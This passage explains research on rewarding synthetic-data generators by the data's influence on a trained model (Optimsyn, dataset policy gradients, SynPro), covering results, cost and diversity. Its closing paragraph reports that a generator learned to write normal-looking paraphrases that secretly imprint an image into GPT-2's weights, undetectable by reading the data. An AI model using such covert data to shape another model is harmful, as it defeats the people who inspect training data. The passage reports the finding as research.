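*Optimsyn* found that datasets close to the validation data in embedding space didn't reliably train better models, while datasets with gradients similar to the validation data's did. For example, two identical password complaints labeled "password" and "billing" have the same text embedding but different gradients, because training on each label changes a sorting model's weights in a different direction.

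To test the influence score, the researchers drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic examples and trained a model on each. Subsets with higher average influence gave higher accuracy, though the gains were smaller at the high end. Average influence explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones.

The researchers then used influence as a GRPO reward, with a fixed penalty for invalid examples, to train a model that writes instructions for a separate, larger generator. A Qwen3-8B model trained on the resulting data scored 57.0% on the history questions of MMLU-Pro, compared with 52.8% for the best existing dataset they tried. Results on medicine were mixed. One of the medical benchmarks, MedQA, isn't an independent test, because the researchers had used its official test questions as the validation set for the reward.

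Thrush and colleagues use a more exact calculation, which they call a dataset policy gradient:

1. The generator writes a batch of examples, each with a training weight of 1.
2. A target model trains on the batch.
3. A program measures the target model's performance and calculates how much it would change if each example's weight rose slightly.
4. That rate of change is the example's reward.

They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, rewarding examples this way approximates rewarding the generator for the trained model's final performance. The approximation improves with larger batches and smaller training steps. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent, a simpler algorithm than Adam, but in their experiments only Adam worked reliably.

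In the experiment that taught the generator to paraphrase in a new language, the researchers also tried three simpler rewards: average embedding similarity to texts in that language (the mean closeness score), a reward based on a language classifier, and one based on edit distance. None of them reliably taught the generator the language. In rare cases, a run with one of them did reach the right language, but only by collapsing and repeating a few words. The dataset policy gradient taught the generator the language with no clear sign of mode collapse.

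The method can take a lot of computation. One experiment updated the generator 200 times, and each update required 98,304 paraphrases and 96 training steps for the target model.

### Can influence replace closeness and diversity?

An influence reward can partly replace a closeness score because it favours examples that help with the validation data, but it doesn't necessarily discourage repetition. Averaged over a validation set, *Optimsyn*'s score is the mean-similarity score with gradients in place of embeddings. If gradient similarities between the tickets equalled the embedding similarities, and the validation set had the target's proportions, password complaints would again score highest and a generator without a KL penalty would collapse onto them.

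*Optimsyn* showed no such collapse, and its instructions became more varied. But it started each example from a different source document and used both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. It computed influence with a model trained on some early synthetic data and did not retrain that model as the output changed, so an example would still receive the full reward however many times it was repeated.

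A generator gets less reward for repeating itself if the target model trains on the generator's earlier output. Once the model has learned to recognise password complaints, another one should help it less than an export request would. Thrush and colleagues train the target model on the current batch and reset it before each new one, so the reward can reflect some repetition within a batch but not across batches.

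A narrow objective can also produce narrow output. In another experiment, Thrush and colleagues rewarded the generator for lowering the target model's loss on one arbitrary 32-character string. The generator learned to write that string, even though none of its prompts contained it. Similarly, if a validation set has no export requests, a generator could learn to stop writing them.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, a system that rewrites web text to train a language model from scratch. When the model stops improving, SynPro updates the generator with a reward for influence on the current model. It also rewards writing quality and faithfulness to the source text. The table shows the effect of removing each reward, measured with a 400-million-parameter model on nine benchmarks.

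| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real text, repeated | 46.8% |
| SynPro, all three rewards | 50.3% |
| Without influence | 49.1% |
| Without faithfulness | 48.5% |
| Without quality | 47.9% |

Removing the quality or faithfulness reward did more damage than removing the influence reward, even though influence had three times the weight of either. Yu and Xiong didn't test influence alone, but the results suggest it would not have been enough. With all three rewards, 99.2% of rewritten texts stayed in the same topic cluster as their source, compared with 42.2% for the untrained generator. Faithfulness means closeness to one source text, so the variety of the output comes largely from the variety of the sources.

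Influence rewards also make it harder to check data by reading it. Thrush and colleagues trained a generator to write paraphrases so that training GPT-2 on them would imprint an image of the number 67 in its weights. The paraphrases still looked like ordinary encyclopedia text. Someone who read them or measured their closeness and diversity would probably have found nothing wrong.
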